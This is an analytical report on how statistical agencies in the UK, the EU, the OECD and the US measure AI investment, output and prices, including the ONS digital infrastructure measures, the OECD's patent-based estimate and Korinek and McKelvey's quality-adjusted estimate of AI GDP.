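In *Redefining investment in digital infrastructure in the UK*, published on the same day in August 2026, ONS tried to capture more of this spending with a wider definition of infrastructure. Its regular measure counts only telecommunications companies' investment in structures such as fiber-optic cables and mobile base stations. The experimental measure adds part of these companies' investment in other buildings, computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, and software and databases. It also adds a second industry, data processing, hosting and web portals, which includes code 63110.

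UK businesses invested £11.2 billion in digital infrastructure in 2025 on the wider measure, compared with £3.6 billion on the regular one. The difference comes from spending ONS relabeled that was already in the accounts, so GDP is unchanged. ONS consulted stakeholders before deciding what proportion of each type of asset counts as infrastructure. It warns readers not to use the figures for policy.

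According to City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned*, investment on the wider measure rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to about £11.6 billion in 2024. It then fell £0.5 billion (4.0%) in 2025, while companies elsewhere were spending record sums on AI.

The fall is poor evidence of a slowdown in data centers, because most of the total probably has little to do with them. ONS cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, which imply that telecommunications companies invested about £9.2 billion in 2024, equal to roughly four-fifths of the ONS total for that year. The two sources use different definitions, but a large part of the money clearly went into broadband and mobile networks. ONS also quotes an industry estimate of £1.75 billion a year for current investment in UK data centers. Even if the wider measure captured all of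 it, data centers would make up about 16% of the 2025 total.

The types of asset also moved in different directions. Investment in computer hardware rose by 54.6% in 2025, to £0.7 billion, its highest level since 2006. ONS attributes the rise mainly to data centers. Investment in software and databases was £3.8 billion. ONS reports that software investment in 2024 was £2.6 billion, or 169%, higher than in 2019, which implies a 2024 level of about £4.1 billion and a fall of roughly £0.3 billion in 2025. The figures don't show whether companies bought less software or rented more of it on short contracts that don't count as investment.

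UK imports of computers and communication equipment rose by £4.7 billion in 2025, while hardware investment on the wider measure rose by less than £0.3 billion. Households and businesses in other industries bought some of these imports, and traders may have re-exported others. Some of the gap could also be data center servers that ONS recorded in industries outside the measure.

The wider measure would miss some or all of the £390 million invested in the imaginary data center. It excludes the property company's £110 million because real estate is not one of the two industries. It also excludes the cloud company's racks because it leaves out "other machinery and equipment", a category that also covers power distribution units and some cooling systems. ONS would count a proportion of the remaining £270 million of servers and software if the cloud company's main business is hosting, but none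 of it if its main business is computer programming.

ONS is considering whether to add the missing machinery and the computer programming industry. Real estate would be harder, since data centers are a tiny part of what that industry builds and owns. The measure also leaves out data, which will become an asset under the 2025 SNA. It is in current prices, so higher server prices alone would raise it.

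ONS plans to adjust for price changes in a later article and to estimate the stock of digital infrastructure as well as annual investment. It will add the wider definition to its regular infrastructure statistics only after an OECD expert group agrees on how to measure these assets.

### What growth figures reveal about AI

Without a figure for AI, economists have looked for signs of it in broad categories. British GDP grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, and the information and communication industries contributed almost half of that, according to Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Investment in computer hardware also rose sharply. Young (2026) reports in *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter* that growth reached 0.7%, the fastest in more than two years, and that the ONS named AI and cloud companies among the drivers.

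ONS can probably name such companies because it sees their individual survey answers and tax data. Identifying them helps explain changes in an industry's figures in a particular quarter, but it does not provide an estimate of AI's contribution, because the same industries include firms that maintain payroll systems and run ordinary websites.

The evidence on investment is weaker. In *AI and growth*, Allas (2026) found that real business investment grew by 3.7% a year in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.5% a year in the previous two years. Allas concluded that official data show some signs of a role for AI but don't confirm it. Investment across the whole economy averaged 18.8% of GDP in the later period, barely above the 18.6% of 2014–19, so any AI boom in British investment has not yet made the total unusually large.

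### The planned AI thematic account

ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, a September 2026 article, sets out a plan to measure AI directly. Like BEA's proposed account, the UK account would regroup items already in the national accounts, so users could compare its totals with GDP but not add them to it. ONS wants to track investment in AI, the production of AI and its use across the economy.

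The definition of AI that ONS gave in August is close to the broad one in the international guidance, but it also covers a "system controlled by a computer program". Taken literally, that phrase could include a whole self-driving tractor, which the international guidance treats as equipment.

ONS has chosen several product categories that it considers relevant to AI and explained why. Starting from products avoids part of the problem with industry codes, because cloud computing is the same product whether a hosting company or a bank sells it. ONS can also use its supply and use tables to trace who makes and buys it.

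But ONS, like BEA, would have to estimate how much of each category is AI, because existing business surveys don't include a question about this split.

ONS also lists residency and economic ownership among the problems it has to solve. These are especially difficult for Britain because many of the largest AI companies there belong to American groups. National accounts cover production by units resident in the country, whoever owns them. If the London laboratory of a US company spends £200 million developing a model and is the model's economic owner, the UK accounts should record £200 million of investment. If the American parent owns the model and pays for the work, the accounts should record £200 million of exported research services and no investment. GDP is the same in both cases, but recorded UK investment in AI differs by £200 million because of an agreement between two parts of one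 company.

Residency also affects figures for AI use. When a British law firm subscribes to an American chatbot, the subscription is an import if the US company sells it and a domestic purchase if the company's British subsidiary does. The subsidiary may then pay most of the money to its parent for use of the model. The law firm is unlikely to know whether the answers come from servers in Britain, Ireland or Virginia. An account of AI use should include the subscription in every case, but an account of British AI production should include only the part that resident companies produced.

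ONS does not appear to have published any estimates from the account by early December 2026. The work is part of its wider plan to improve its surveys and economic statistics, and ONS intends to publish a series of articles on the digital economy. Until those articles include numbers, nobody can use the account to determine how much of the growth in 2026 came from AI.

### The government's list of AI companies

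The UK government already publishes figures for an AI sector, using a method that starts from companies instead of products. Its *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025), led by the research firm Perspective Economics, counted 5,862 AI companies with AI-related revenue of £23.9 billion, value added of £11.8 billion and 86,139 employees. The government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study* collection page gives the series' range as 2022 to 2025, but the 2024 edition appears to be the latest with published results.

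There is no industry code for AI, so the researchers had to find AI companies themselves. They used language models to help search websites, news, social media and official records, and compared what they found with a list of AI activities. They included companies that create AI infrastructure, develop AI products or provide AI services, but not those that only use AI made by others. The UK government acknowledges that this distinction has become difficult to make. For example, a firm that builds a legal research tool on another company's model could be classified either way.

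The researchers then divided the companies into two groups. "Dedicated" companies earn most of their revenue from their own AI, and the study counts all their activity. "Diversified" companies sell AI as part of a wider business, and the study counts a share of their revenue and value added equal to the estimated share of their staff who work on AI. For example, if 500 of a company's 10,000 employees work on AI and its revenue is £2 billion, the study attributes £100 million of that revenue to AI.

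This calculation assumes that AI staff bring in as much revenue per person as their colleagues. It is probably inaccurate for cloud companies, where a few engineers can run servers that bring in hundreds of millions of pounds. The assumption matters because diversified companies account for about £19 billion of the £23.9 billion, and for 96% of revenue growth since 2023.

Total revenue in the study rose by 68% in 2024 and value added by 103%. Some of this growth probably came from companies changing how they described themselves. The number of large companies in the study rose from 159 to 320, which the researchers attribute partly to new AI services and partly to companies mentioning AI more often when they describe their products. The researchers applied stricter criteria in 2024 to guard against marketing claims, but a company that has sold data analysis for years and now calls it AI can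 still add to the total.

The arrival of large companies may also explain why value added grew faster than revenue. In the first edition, for 2022, the UK government estimated that large AI companies generated 60p of value added per pound of revenue, and smaller ones much less. The sector average rose from 35p in 2022 to 49p in 2024.

The figures for dedicated companies are harder to explain. Their revenue rose from £4.4 billion to £4.9 billion in 2024, while their value added rose from £1.2 billion to £2.2 billion. Since value added is output minus inputs, these companies would have had to cut their spending on inputs by about £0.5 billion while expanding. That is possible, but the estimates may be too rough to support a growth rate for a single year.

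A product-based account and a list of companies would give different totals even if both were perfectly accurate, because they cover different activities.

| Activity | Product-based AI account | AI sector study |
|---|---|---|
| A British retailer rents AI from an American company | Counted as use of AI and as an import | Not counted, because the retailer only adopts AI |
| A bank's staff write an AI program for the bank | Counted as investment in software | Not counted, unless the bank also sells AI |
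| A dedicated AI company does some ordinary IT consulting | Not counted | Counted with the rest of the company's revenue |
| A cloud company buys AI servers | Counted if ONS includes equipment | Not counted as output |
| A start-up raises £10 million by selling shares | Not counted, because nothing has been produced | Counted as investment in the company |

The last row shows how the two approaches use the word "investment" differently. The UK government reports £2.9 billion of investment in dedicated AI companies in 2024, which is money that investors paid for stakes in them. It becomes fixed investment only if the companies spend it on assets such as servers or software, not on advertising. The study also lists 51 foreign AI projects in Britain worth more than £15 billion in total. That is more than all the digital infrastructure investment ONS found for 2024, but companies may spread such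 projects over many years or cancel them.

For now, only the sector study provides a total for AI, and it can include new companies within a year or so of their appearing. But its estimate of £11.8 billion, a little under 0.5% of British value added, covers only businesses that sell AI. It excludes AI programs that other businesses, such as manufacturers, write for their own use, and any resulting growth in those businesses' output.

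## European Union classifications and AI statistics

The EU's 27 member countries compile their national accounts under legally binding rules, which makes their figures easier to compare but the rules slow to change. Eurostat's tables include investment in computer hardware and software but have no line for AI or data centers. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* gives the most detailed estimate of AI investment, €257 billion for 2023, but only half of that would count as fixed investment in national accounts.

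### New industry codes for cloud computing

Most European statistics have used the NACE Rev. 2 industry classification since 2008. It puts companies that run data centers for others in class 63.11. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *631100 Data processing, hosting and related activities* describes the Swiss version of this class in dated terms, such as web hosting, data entry and shared time on mainframe computers.

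In the new version, NACE Rev. 2.1, class 63.10 covers "computing infrastructure, data processing, hosting and related activities". According to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *631000 Computing infrastructure, data processing, hosting and related activities*, the class explicitly includes cloud infrastructure and the platforms on which customers run their own programs. Software publishing stays in division 58, and computer programming in division 62.

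The new class makes it clearer where a cloud company belongs, but AI still has no class of its own. A lab that sells chatbot subscriptions could fall under software publishing, a lab that builds models to order under programming, and a company that rents chips to both under computing infrastructure. Each company's code still depends on its main activity.

The new version generally applies to periods from January 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/471* (2025) sets later dates for many statistics.

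| Statistics | When NACE Rev. 2.1 applies |
|---|---|
| Labor force; structure of earnings | Periods from January 2026 |
| Level and composition of labor costs | Periods from January 2028 |
| National accounts | Data sent to Eurostat from September 2029 |
| Household consumption and time use | Periods from January 2030 |

For several years, an economist comparing a cloud industry's workforce with its value added may have to combine figures from two classifications. National offices are also adopting the new codes at different speeds. The Statistical Office of the Slovak Republic switched its reference register of businesses to the new codes in January 2026 but is keeping the old ones in its national publications until 2028. In Ireland, guidance for the Central Statistics Office's *Services Producer Price Survey* combines the new title of division 63 with the old class numbers.

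Eurostat's *Use of NACE Rev. 2.1 in European statistics* explains that Eurostat and national offices will recalculate past figures under the new codes to keep long series usable. For some statistics, countries will also report under both versions of NACE for a time. Recalculation is simple when a whole class moves, but when a class splits, statisticians have to estimate how much of its past output belonged to each part. An error in the estimate for 2019, for example, would distort the measured growth of cloud computing since then.

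Even then, the new class may be hard to find in national accounts, because Eurostat's most detailed industry accounts divide the economy into 64 industries and currently combine hosting with computer programming.

### Hardware and software in Eurostat's tables

Eurostat publishes annual investment by industry and type of asset. The categories closest to AI are computer hardware, telecommunications equipment, R&D, and "computer software and databases", which is a single item. A German data center is as hard to identify in these data as a British one, because its servers, software and building are counted in separate categories that also cover other uses.

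Coverage is also uneven. When the OECD prepared its estimate for 2023, Eurostat had no breakdown of hardware investment between the public and private sectors for Germany, Poland, Hungary, Croatia or Bulgaria. The OECD filled the gap for Germany with ratios from Austria and Sweden. Countries can also obtain temporary exemptions from the reporting rules. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1251* (2024) gave Bulgaria one for its annual figures on investment in information and communications technology (ICT) equipment.

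AI spending is also hard to track through government budgets. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, found no consistent EU-wide method for labeling it. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, funds AI under several headings and has no separate budget line for it.

The EU's best-known AI figure, the €200 billion InvestAI initiative of February 2025, is a target. It combines €150 billion that companies and investors pledged with €50 billion that the European Commission promised to add. Some of this money may go to salaries or share purchases, which would not count as fixed investment, and companies may never spend the rest.

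### Revising the European System of Accounts

The European System of Accounts (ESA) is the EU's version of the international standard, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The current edition, ESA 2010, follows the 2008 SNA. Countries have used ESA 2010 since September 2014. One annex to the ESA regulation sets out the methods, and another lists the tables that countries must send to Eurostat.

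The European Commission began consulting in June 2024 on revising the ESA to match the 2025 SNA. *Update to the European System of Accounts (ESA)* (Jurkoniene, 2025), a Eurostat presentation, gives a timetable of a Commission proposal by the end of 2026, legislation in 2027–2028, and use of the new system in 2029–2030.

The EU's list of required tables may affect AI statistics more than its methods do. The separate AI line is optional in the 2025 SNA, but the EU could make it compulsory for its members by adding it to the list.

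EU institutions also use ESA figures to calculate countries' contributions to the EU budget, monitor government deficits and distribute regional funds. Counting data as an asset raises GDP, so it could lower a country's deficit-to-GDP ratio without any change in its finances, which is one reason for the EU to move carefully. The law firm Abreu Advogados expects ESA 2010 to remain in use for administrative purposes for several years alongside the new system, as its predecessor did.

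The new ESA could take effect at about the same time as the new industry codes. If a country's first figures under the new rules show 20% more investment by its computing industries, some of the increase may come from companies reclassified into those industries, some from counting data as investment rather than as a cost, and some from actual growth. Users can tell these apart only if the country also revises its earlier figures for both changes.

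### The OECD's estimate of AI investment

The OECD and the European Commission published their estimate in September 2025, without waiting for new surveys or accounts. OECD's *Measuring AI investment* describes the method as experimental. It takes total spending on ten items, mostly from Eurostat, and multiplies each by an estimate of AI's share:

AI investment = sum over items of (total spending × AI share)

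The research database EUKLEMS & INTANProd provides the data on training, brands, design and organizational capital (a firm's knowledge of how to run itself). The table groups the ten items into the OECD's four categories.

| Category | EU, 2023 | Main indicator of AI's share | In fixed investment under the 2008 SNA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills: pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, corporate training | €105.3 billion | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | Not as a separate asset |
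| Data and equipment: hardware, software and databases, telecommunications equipment | €95.4 billion | AI patents relative to ICT patents | Yes |
| R&D | €33.4 billion | Average of AI's shares of patents and scientific publications | Yes |
| Organizational capital, brands and design | €22.9 billion | AI's share of all patents | Generally no |

In France, for example, the number of AI patents was 20.7% of the number of ICT patents. The OECD therefore counted 20.7% of the country's roughly €91 billion investment in software and databases, or €18.9 billion, as AI. This assumes that companies buy AI in the same proportion as inventors patent it.

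The assumption gives strange results in small countries. Lithuania had a third more AI patents than ICT patents, which is possible because the OECD identified the two groups in different ways. Its €1.3 billion of investment in software and databases therefore led to an estimate of €1.7 billion for AI software and databases. Romania had no AI patents, so its estimated AI investment in both software and hardware was zero.

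The largest item is the pay of ICT specialists, at €101.3 billion. Nobody had counted AI specialists in each country, so the OECD estimated their share of ICT specialists by dividing the number of university places on courses with AI content in 2020–21 by the number of ICT specialists with degrees. This compares students with workers. By this measure, 57% of Romania's ICT specialists worked on AI and none of Slovenia's did.

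The OECD gives a range of €220–294 billion, but the true uncertainty is probably much larger. To get the range, the OECD multiplied each share by one plus or minus that share's standard deviation across countries. AI's share of all patents averages about 3%, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. Adding one standard deviation would raise the share to about 5.3%, but the OECD's method multiplies it by 1.023, which raises it only to about 3.1%.

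A second test replaced some of the patent shares with averages of two indicators. The EU total fell by 6%, to €242 billion, but Romania's rose by 77% and Greece's fell by 35%. The EU total is therefore less sensitive to the choice of indicator than the national figures, although both versions use the same doubtful estimate for specialists' pay.

Patents also make the estimate slow to respond to events. The most recent patent data were for 2021. Estimated investment in data and equipment was about €20 billion in 2015 and just under €100 billion in 2023. It fell between 2022 and 2023, mainly because AI's share of patents had fallen, although 2023 was the first full year after the release of ChatGPT and companies' interest in AI was growing quickly.

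### Comparison with the United States

The comparison with the United States covers only R&D and data and equipment. On this narrower basis, the OECD put AI investment in 2023 at €313.9 billion in the United States and €128.8 billion in the EU.

| Item | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | €89.8 billion | €33.4 billion |
| Software and databases | €162.0 billion | €67.0 billion |
| Computer hardware | €31.5 billion | €15.3 billion |
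| Telecommunications equipment | €30.6 billion | €13.1 billion |

In October 2025, the OECD corrected the rounded figure for US R&D in the paper's text to €90 billion, closer to the estimate of €89.8 billion. A larger problem remains, which is that patent rules and habits differ between the two economies. If software is easier to patent in the United States, the method could produce a higher AI estimate there even if companies in both places spent the same share of their budgets on AI.

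### How the estimate differs from fixed investment

R&D, data and equipment make up €128.8 billion of the EU total and are the only parts that match assets in the 2008 SNA. The rest is mostly pay, which is not in itself fixed investment.

The OECD's method can also count the same work twice. If a bank pays €1 million to AI specialists who write a program for it, the method counts their pay under skills and also counts part of the program, which national accounts value at cost, under software. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* defends the broad definition by arguing that AI is still immature, so both building skills and using them can be seen as investment. That may be reasonable for a study of how countries prepare for AI, but it means that €257 billion divided by GDP is not AI's share of the economy.

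The estimate also leaves out data center buildings and energy investment, both of which national accounts include. It omits companies' AI subscriptions too, which national accounts also exclude from fixed investment.

The choice of definition can change the total more than tenfold. AI Watch, a project of the Commission's research center, also started from national accounts data and estimated AI investment in the EU at €12.7–16 billion in 2020. Investment grew over the next three years, but growth is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

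This makes it hard to judge whether the EU has met its goals. The OECD blog post *What gets measured gets managed* compares the €257 billion with the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030 and concludes that the EU had largely met the target in 2023. Yet the EU set that target in 2018, years before this method existed. If policymakers had something closer to AI Watch's definition in mind, the comparison shows little about whether they met it.

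The European Commission (2026) nevertheless plans to use the method in its AI Observatory, which will monitor AI across the EU. The OECD intends to add 2024 and 2025 once the underlying data are complete, and is considering better estimates of AI's shares and separate figures for imports and exports. Eurostat's survey of AI use by firms does not measure investment, so it can't supply the missing figures in the meantime.

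### Ireland: when investment follows intellectual property

The OECD estimates that AI investment in Ireland was more than €1,600 per person in 2023, the highest in the EU, where the average was about €570. R&D made up almost half of the Irish figure, compared with 13% for the EU as a whole.

The OECD's figures imply that total R&D investment in Ireland was about €52 billion, roughly the same as in France, which has about 13 times as many people. Irish laboratories did less research than French ones, but multinational companies hold valuable intellectual property in Irish subsidiaries. When a subsidiary buys patents or research from abroad, the Irish accounts record the purchase as investment. The OECD's method then classifies about 8% of that investment as AI.

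Suppose a US technology group's Irish subsidiary buys the patents behind an AI product from another part of the group for €10 billion. Irish investment and imports both rise by €10 billion, so GDP doesn't change. The subsidiary then earns €3 billion a year by licensing the patents to customers abroad. If it has no other costs, Irish GDP rises by €3 billion a year, even if nobody in Ireland works on the product. Ireland's real GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, when several multinationals moved assets there.

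Gross national income (GNI) removes part of this distortion by subtracting profits that belong to foreign owners. If the patents lose €2 billion of value a year, the subsidiary's profit after depreciation is €1 billion, and subtracting it still leaves €2 billion of the original €3 billion in GNI. The CSO therefore publishes modified GNI, often written GNI*, which also subtracts the depreciation of such imported intellectual property, so in this example, ignoring tax, modified GNI does not rise. It is also adjusted for leased aircraft and for companies that have moved only their headquarters to Ireland. In recent years, modified GNI has been less than three-fifths of GDP.

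The CSO also publishes modified domestic demand, which adds up consumption, government spending and investment but leaves out aircraft for leasing and intellectual property bought from abroad. Economists use it to avoid some of the distortions that multinationals cause in GDP, and it is a better guide than GDP to spending inside Ireland. However, it could overstate growth in Irish production during a data center boom. If a US cloud company imports €250 million of servers for a site near Dublin, modified domestic demand rises by €250 million, because it includes equipment and does not subtract imports. GDP does subtract them, so it doesn't change until the servers start producing services.

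## Prices, quality change and the size of AI output

Most official figures for AI are sums of money. When the price of AI changes quickly, these sums are a poor measure of how much AI an economy produces. To measure the quantity, statisticians have to divide spending by a deflator that tracks AI prices.

Suppose that in one year customers double their spending on an AI service while the price of an answer of a given quality falls by 90%, to 0.1 times its earlier level. Real output is then 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 times as large. A statistician who missed the fall in price would record only a doubling in real output.

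It is often hard to tell whether a price has fallen. A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot still pays $20 after the developer installs a better model, so the bill doesn't show whether the household is getting more for its money.

### How Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI output

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a May 2026 working paper, Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimated that quality-adjusted US AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, but this paper was not part of his work there.

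No agency records spending on AI computing, so Korinek and McKelvey estimated it from electricity use. A chip of a given type does a fairly predictable amount of work per unit of power. They used projections of AI data centers' power use and data on the chips installed there to calculate how many hours each type of chip ran. They then multiplied the hours by rental prices to get what the computing would have cost if its users had rented all of it. The total was $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025.

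The quantity of computing grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. The two growth rates imply that the price of computing fell by about 22% a year. This decline reflects only the move to newer chips, because Korinek and McKelvey held the rent for each type of chip constant.

The paper checks its estimate against a second one based on worldwide chip sales, which shows spending growth of 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025, compared with 145% and 142% for the United States. The paper considers the two estimates consistent after allowing for their different geographic coverage, but the gap for 2024 is large.

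They then divided the computing between inference, which serves users, and research and training. There are hardly any data on this, so they assumed an even split.

For inference, they used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. They grouped models into tiers by benchmark performance and followed the lowest price per million tokens in each tier. A new tier entered the index only in the month after its first appearance, so the launch of an expensive model did not count as a price rise. On average, prices fell by 97% a year, so a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens each year. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2), and the price of an answer fell by 94% a year.

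The calculation for training uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds a year, so each unit of computing counts as almost three times as much training as it did a year earlier.

| Measure | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Quantity of computing | 212% | 214% |
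| Inference, adjusted for quality | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Training, adjusted for quality | 782% | 788% |
| All AI output, adjusted for quality | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Growth of 2,290% means output was 23.9 times the previous year's, while spending was 2.45 times the previous year's. Dividing the increase in spending by the increase in output (2.45 ÷ 23.9) gives an implied price of about 0.10 times the previous year's, a fall of nearly 90%.

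In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), Korinek and McKelvey call algorithmic progress the largest force behind this growth, ahead of new data centers and better chips. Their inference figures fit that description, since output rose 39-fold in 2024 while computing rose about threefold, which leaves a factor of 12.5 for everything else. However, that factor also includes any price cuts that providers made for other reasons, such as competition.

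### What "AI GDP" includes

Korinek and McKelvey then imagine that all AI data centers and labs stand on an island that buys electricity and labor from the rest of the economy. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of what it produces minus the cost of what it buys.

| Component in 2025 | Amount | Treatment in ordinary US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $109.6 billion | Investment, if developers report the cost |
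| AI services | $164.4 billion | A direct addition only when final users buy them |
| Electricity | −$11.9 billion | Deducted as an input |
| Labor | −$11.3 billion | Not deducted, because pay is part of value added |
| AI GDP | $250.7 billion | |

The total is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Korinek and McKelvey estimated the figure for AI services, rather than using recorded revenue, by multiplying the computing cost of inference by 1.5, based on rough evidence about AI companies' margins. One advantage of this method is that it includes free chatbots, which have costs but no sales.

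Adjusted for quality and measured in 2023 prices, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to $31.2 trillion in 2025, which is more than all of US GDP in 2023. The 2025 figure should not be compared with the size of the economy, because it values the enormous quantity of AI produced that year at 2023 prices, and nobody would have bought that much at those prices.

### What official price indexes record

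Official price indexes for related products have not fallen by anything close to 90%. In BEA's *Gross domestic purchases* series, the price index for computers was 95.3 in 2025 (2017 = 100), almost unchanged from 95.7 in 2021. The index covers laptops as well as servers, so it may not match the price of AI computing, but a steady fall of 22% a year would have cut the price of AI computing by more than 60% over the same period. An error in the deflator for imported servers may have little effect on GDP, because it would understate both investment and imports.

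Cloud prices have also been stable. BLS's *Producer Price Index by Industry* for data processing and hosting was 122.7 in April 2026 (December 2000 = 100), slightly lower than in December 2025. When a cloud company replaces one service with a better one, BLS has generally assumed that the price changed by the same percentage as the average for similar services. In 2017, Amazon said that its new rental computers performed 14% better than the previous generation at the same price. A full quality adjustment would show a price fall of 12%, since 1 ÷ 1.14 = 0.88. BLS's method would show no change if the prices of similar services had not moved.

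BLS has a more precise method, called hedonic adjustment, for products with measurable features. Its statisticians compare prices in two periods with a regression such as:

log of price = constant + δ × (1 in the second period, 0 in the first) + effects of speed, memory and other features

The coefficient δ is the change in price that the features do not explain. If δ is −0.22, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 20%, because e^−0.22 = 0.80. The BLS paper *Hedonic price adjustment techniques* reports that the agency has used this approach for microprocessors since January 2018 and that a model for cloud computing is still in development. In tests on Amazon's cloud prices from 2017 to 2019, BLS economists found a price change in only two of eight quarterly comparisons. They could measure a rented computer's memory and processor, but a chatbot has no equally obvious list of features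 that determine its price.

Consumer software has been the most difficult case. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), reports that BEA's price index for this category fell by an average of 5.3% a year for 25 years, then rose at an annual rate of 73% between November 2025 and March 2026. BEA was using the corresponding component of BLS's consumer price index (CPI). Schwab (2026) reports that this component rose a record 17% in the year to June.

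BLS makes no explicit quality adjustment to this index, which follows the price of the same item from month to month. When software came in boxes, this method captured some improvements indirectly, because shops discounted the old version once a better one was on sale. A subscription that improves continuously has no old version to discount. If its publisher adds an AI assistant and raises the price from $10 to $13, BLS may record 30% inflation even though the customer is getting more.

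Barbarino and colleagues tested how much a quality adjustment could matter. They compared successive AI models from three developers on a wide range of benchmarks and found an average improvement of 39.4% over the four months. If a quarter of that improvement carried over to consumer software, the annualized rise in software prices would shrink from 74% to 31%, and if half did, it would shrink to less than 2%. The result depends heavily on the fraction assumed, and they offer no evidence for either one.

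They report lower figures for the whole category, 22% and 1%, because they first remove the effect of flash drives, which are in the CPI index but not in BEA's category. This step looks mistaken because they subtract the flash drives' price rise but keep their 30% weight, as if those prices had not changed. Taking flash drives out altogether would leave software with its full rise of 74%.

In its annual update of September 30, 2026, BEA replaced the CPI index with a composite of that index and two producer price indexes, one for game software and one for hosting and related services. BEA (2026) said the composite would better reflect the products in the category. It did not announce any adjustment for the quality of AI.

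None of these indexes tracks the price of AI services separately, and as of early December 2026 neither BEA nor BLS appears to have published one that does. An AI app could be among the items that BLS samples for the CPI, but it would have little influence on the index. Software and accessories made up 0.027% of the CPI in December 2024, according to BLS.

### Does the same score mean the same value?

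Korinek and McKelvey's deflator treats two models with similar benchmark scores as the same product. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens. A year later, another model with the same score as that one costs $0.30, and a new best model costs $10. The method counts $10 spent on the new best model as about 33 times as much output as $10 spent on the best model the year before.

A reasonable argument for this is that customers who could get last year's quality for $0.30 but choose to pay $10 presumably think the improvement is worth the difference. But many may use whatever their software offers, or pay for the best model to do work the old one did equally well. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people use overpowered models for simple tasks, and that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain.

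The prices may also be unrepresentative. The index follows the cheapest model in each tier on one marketplace, and it includes only the price of the text customers send, not the text they get back. A company with a long contract or a household with a flat monthly subscription may not have had a price cut.

Another weakness is that Korinek and McKelvey's method works only if providers' profit margins stay about the same, because it combines the cost of computing with an index of selling prices. If providers cut prices by accepting lower margins, the method counts the cut as extra output. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins are positive but modest, which doesn't show whether margins have changed.

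The assumed split of computing also affects the result. If 70% of computing went to research and training instead of half, growth in AI output in 2024 would be about 1,690% instead of 2,290%. Nominal AI GDP in 2025 would fall much less, from $251 billion to about $233 billion.

The most important uncertainty is probably the inference deflator. It implies that a unit of computing produced 12.5 times as much inference as a year earlier, but only about three times as much training. If inference had improved only as fast as training, total output would have grown by about 780%. Even the unadjusted quantity of computing more than tripled each year. Korinek and McKelvey's conclusion that AI output is growing much faster than spending on it is therefore well supported, but the 2,000% figure is not reliable enough to use as an ordinary growth rate. A review of their work, *Measuring the AI Economy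 Before GDP Can See It*, similarly argues for treating the figures as signals of productive capacity and publishing them with ranges.

### AI as an input to other products

Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that GDP already includes spending on AI. The dispute is over quality, where it matters who uses the AI.

Research and training account for $110 billion of AI GDP. BEA values this work at cost and does not assume that the same computing produces three times as much research each year. The other large component, AI services, goes partly to businesses. Korinek and McKelvey say that most AI production counts as an intermediate input under standard accounting.

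Better inputs raise real GDP only if the businesses that buy them produce more or better products. Suppose a bank spends $1 million on AI to check loan applications, and the next year another $1 million buys 16 times as much. If the bank checks the same number of applications with the same staff, a statistician who records that the AI company produced 16 times as much must also record that the bank used 16 times as much. The AI company's real value added rises, the bank's falls by the same amount, and GDP does not change.

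At the other extreme, all the improvement could pass into what households and other final users buy. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that this would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, which they present as an upper bound on how much AI is distorting GDP. They agree with studies of the internet and computer chips that found measurement errors too small to explain weak productivity growth. But they expect AI to differ eventually because it could replace human labor, whereas earlier technologies still needed people to use them.

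### How index weights change the result

Even the upper bound depends on whether statisticians use old or new prices to value each quantity when they add AI to everything else.

A hypothetical economy spends $1 billion on AI and $999 billion on everything else. The next year, AI spending doubles to $2 billion and the price of AI falls by 90%, so AI output rises twentyfold. Nothing else changes. At first-year prices, the second year's AI output is worth $20 billion, and the economy grows from $1,000 billion to $1,019 billion, or 1.9%. At second-year prices, the first year's AI output is worth only $0.1 billion, and the economy grows from $999.1 billion to $1,001 billion, or 0.19%.

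BEA uses a Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two results:

√(1.019 × 1.0019) = 1.0104, or growth of 1.04%

BEA also chains its indexes. It measures growth over short steps, updates the weights at each step and multiplies the results. The length of the steps also affects the result. The last row of the table assumes that AI spending and prices change smoothly over the year.

| Method | Measured growth of the economy |
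|---|---|
| First-year prices | 1.90% |
| Second-year prices | 0.19% |
| Fisher index, one annual step | 1.04% |
| Fisher index, four quarterly steps | 0.46% |

For most products, the choice between first-year and second-year prices hardly matters. If the price of AI had fallen by 5% instead of 90%, growth would be about 0.11% with either.

Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is just as sensitive to how the index is calculated. By their estimates, AI services were about 0.1% of US GDP in 2023, and output rose 39-fold in 2024. That increase adds 3.8 percentage points to growth at 2023 prices, 0.2 points at 2024 prices and 2 points with an annual Fisher index, which matches their figure. If the index were chained quarterly, the increase would add only about 0.6 points.

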